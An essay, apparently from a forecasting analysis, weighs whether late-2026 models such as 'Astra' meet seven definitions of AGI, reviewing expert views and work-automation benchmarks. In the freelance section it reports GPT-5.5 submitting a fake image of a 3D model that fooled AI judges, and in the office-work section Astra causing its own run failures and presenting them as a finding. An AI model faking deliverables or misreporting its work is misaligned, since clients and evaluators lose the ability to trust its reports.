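Brockman was more cautious in a full interview than in the headlines. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, he called AGI "blurry" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize, but it hadn't worked out that way. He thought some model would cross most people's threshold for AGI around now, perhaps Astra, the model before it, or the one after. He could be right even if Astra fails every strict definition, because he was predicting what most people will accept.

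R&D World reports that Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that year that AI had achieved AGI, by which he meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. He didn't give a new definition in September, and under the earlier one, AGI had by his account arrived before Astra. He also has a stake in the answer, as Gary Marcus soon suggested. Fortune (2026) notes that Huang's post mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained the model.

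In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester agreed that AGI was here, but set a very low bar. Its lowest stage of AGI only has to work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision. A specialist system could do that, so this stage hardly requires generality.

Toby Walsh, who ran the 2017 survey about occupations, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. He is probably right, since even GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, gets about 2% of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam wrong on a single try. But people get some of them wrong too, so a failure like that wouldn't do much to settle whether Astra is generally intelligent.

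Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is an equally good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unsupported and to avoid concluding that Astra isn't AGI.

Musser reports that two pioneers of the field wanted more than Astra offers. Ben Goertzel found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach said a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet. Like Chollet, Bach is judging how efficiently a system learns. Goertzel's complaint is odder, since a machine that could do everything he can would easily match one well-educated adult.

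### How Astra compares with the proposed tests

AGI Society lists many tests, but it had direct results for Astra on only some of them. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed. Astra did best on newer tests. For example, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

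Astra also needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. But ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is much messier. Marcus's first reaction, reproduced in the online discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, was similar. He called the result impressive, asked how robust the ability was, and suspected that Astra would do best on tasks with verifiable answers and struggle with open-ended ones.

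### The comment in Nature

The claim that AI already has human-level intelligence predates Astra. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks made it in a February 2026 Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and counted success in Turing's imitation game as evidence.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands the reply they published in Nature. They object that tests isolate narrow skills, that developers train models for the tests, and that chatbots have passed for human by exploiting gullible judges. They add that very different processes can produce similar behavior. For example, pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even among photographs they have never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason as we do.

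The pigeon argument is useful to a forecaster only if the different process eventually leads to different behavior. In another of the paper's examples, it leads to a difference that an editor relying on the model would eventually notice. Language models and people often reached the same verdicts when they rated the reliability of news outlets, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the models tended to answer confidently while people tended to withhold judgment.

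Quattrociocchi and colleagues also complain that others have redefined AGI in economic terms, when it originally meant flexible ability in new situations. The complaint is only partly fair, since Gubrud's original definition was about replacing people in industrial and military work.

They described AI's mathematical proofs as isolated results that mostly came from rapid search through known techniques. That description is now outdated. Within the year, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and, with some human guidance, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and computers had checked both proofs. Their argument that high test scores hadn't led to comparable results in real jobs has held up better, though it relied on economic studies from 2023 to 2025. Several newer tests measure performance in real jobs more directly.

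### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation and data analysis. 凤凰网's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and that the projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, an average of about $600. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different center stone.

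The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three people compare the result with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs, part of the company that helped create the index, reports that the judges agree 94.4% of the time.

When Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to 凤凰网. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the rest. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that all three models beat every model tested before them. Astra and Fable 5.2 came out later, so the best current score is probably higher.

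The harness had improved along with the models. A second agent now inspected the work as a demanding client would, and requested changes until it found no more faults or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget limit was $150 per project, three times the limit for the other models, because it costs more to run.

The researchers also tried replacing the human judges with AI. The AI judges had been accurate for older models, but they overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold, which would have put it ahead of the score that people gave Fable 5. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, which a judge could only discover by opening the 3D model itself. A question writer who uses such an index should therefore specify human judges.

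### Office work

Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

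In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart. As Marcus had suspected, the models did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that needed judgment.

The result is slightly too harsh, because Epoch had removed the task of making a basic chart after Fable 5.1 became good enough to do it. But newer models haven't changed the conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard.

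Scores of 65% on Epoch's tasks and 16% on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects may reflect similar abilities, because Epoch gives partial credit and the Remote Labor Index doesn't. For example, if a project has ten independent requirements and a system meets each one 83% of the time, it will meet all ten only about 16% of the time.

Scores can also rise quickly. Agents' Last Exam is a test from the University of California, Berkeley, with tasks from more than 50 industries. The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) reported that every model scored below 25% on it in July. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 59.3% on it and 41.4% on another test, AutomationBench.

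Some tests cover a much narrower range of work. In late September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 75.5% on tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that would take a professional several hours. That score is only weak evidence of how well the model would perform in the rest of the economy.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Agents' Last Exam and OpenAI's GDPval, another test of professional work, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. GDPx instead has 206 tasks in 11 fields where Kan and colleagues expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and it leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score in November, despite being weak at software engineering. This selection makes sense for comparing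 expensive models, but finding out whether AI can do most economically valuable work requires the broader sample.

METR's time horizon covers only software tasks. In May 2026, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take a human expert 3 hours and 6 minutes, with 80% reliability. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecasts 2030 for eight-hour tasks, and the median superforecaster forecasts 2028. But even a very long time horizon wouldn't show that AI can do other kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer weren't reliably harder for AI.

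### Seven definitions and two verdicts each

The table applies seven definitions to the systems that existed in early December 2026. In the single-system column, one system must meet the whole standard, even if the definition allows several machines to share the work. In the other column, any existing systems can share the work, even if the definition doesn't allow it. "Undecidable" means that nobody has run the necessary test or that the wording leaves out something a judge would need to know.

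| Definition | Best single system | All existing systems together |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Not met: the best language models can't do housework or wire a house | Not met: no robot has wired a house either |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not met: far more than 10% of tasks are physical | Not met: robots still can't do most nursing, cleaning or building work |
| The 2026 panel | Not met: Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fall short of Epoch's employee standard | Not met: using the best model for each of Epoch's tasks would still have produced work that needed fixing |
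| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Undecidable: nobody has put one system through all four tests | Undecidable: outsiders can't check how many SAT papers a model trained on |
| Metaculus, general AI | Undecidable: no system has publicly built the model Ferrari and passed the other tests | Undecidable: no robot has publicly built the model Ferrari |
| Ten-domain score | Not met: leading models rely on notes for long-term memory | Undecidable: a database could supply the memory, but nobody has scored a collection |
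| OpenAI's charter | Undecidable: the charter doesn't say which humans AI must outperform | Undecidable, for the same reason |

The systems of late 2026 don't clearly meet any definition on the list, and letting them share the work changes the verdict only for the ten-domain definition. Adding specialist systems doesn't help much because they lack most of the abilities that general systems lack. Waymo's cars can drive, which a language model can't, but people are still needed to clean hospitals and rewire houses.

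Combining general systems doesn't help enough either. Even if no two of the three best agents on the Remote Labor Index had completed the same project, together they would have completed only about 30% of the projects. Their real total is probably lower, because a project that is easy for one agent is likely to be easy for the others.

The verdict under the panel's definition is firmer than 11 tasks at one organization might suggest. The definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI fails to meet it by falling short in just one, and Epoch's tasks include both research and graphic design. The panel also sets a higher bar than Epoch, requiring AI to beat the professional at the 90th percentile rather than perform like an acceptable employee. The panel has not voted yet.

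The definition in OpenAI's charter is undecidable for a different reason. A judge could have excellent evidence and still not know whether to compare AI with professionals or with adults chosen at random. AI falls well short of professionals, as the freelance projects show, but it might do very well against random adults, since most people couldn't make a 3D model of a ring at all.

The charter also doesn't say how to measure "most" work. If desk jobs account for 55% of wages and AI can do no physical work, it would have to outperform people at about 91% of desk work to cover half of all wages (50 divided by 55). If specialist systems could also do driving jobs worth another 5%, the requirement would drop to about 82%. A collection could therefore meet the charter somewhat sooner than one general system, but a judge would first have to decide which humans the systems must outperform.

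The result on the ten-domain score depends on what counts as memory. Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't much matter whether a system keeps its memories in the model's weights or in notes it writes for itself, and that he was amazed at how well notes had worked. A grader who followed Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count such notes as another workaround and give Astra few points for long-term memory storage. Astra then couldn't match a well-educated adult in every domain, however well it did in the others.

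A collection could include a database that can retrieve an address it received earlier in the day, so the collection would have this ability even if its language model didn't. Full marks would depend on whether the other parts can use the stored information when a task requires it, which test questions for memory alone might not show.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reaches a more favorable verdict with a definition that is easier to meet. Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, which excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs. After using Fable 5.2 before its release, Mollick judged it "almost" AGI. It fell short because it was still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks.

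Some of the undecidable verdicts would be fairly easy to settle. Someone could give Astra 100 hours with *Montezuma's Revenge*, and its results on unfamiliar puzzle games suggest it might do well. Graders could also score the newest models in all ten domains, which would show whether anything besides memory is still missing. The limit on SAT papers in the training data is harder to check, because models learn from enormous amounts of text and companies rarely say exactly what it contains. Unless a developer opens its training data to an auditor, a model could pass all four tests for weakly general AI and a judge still couldn't be sure it had met the criteria.
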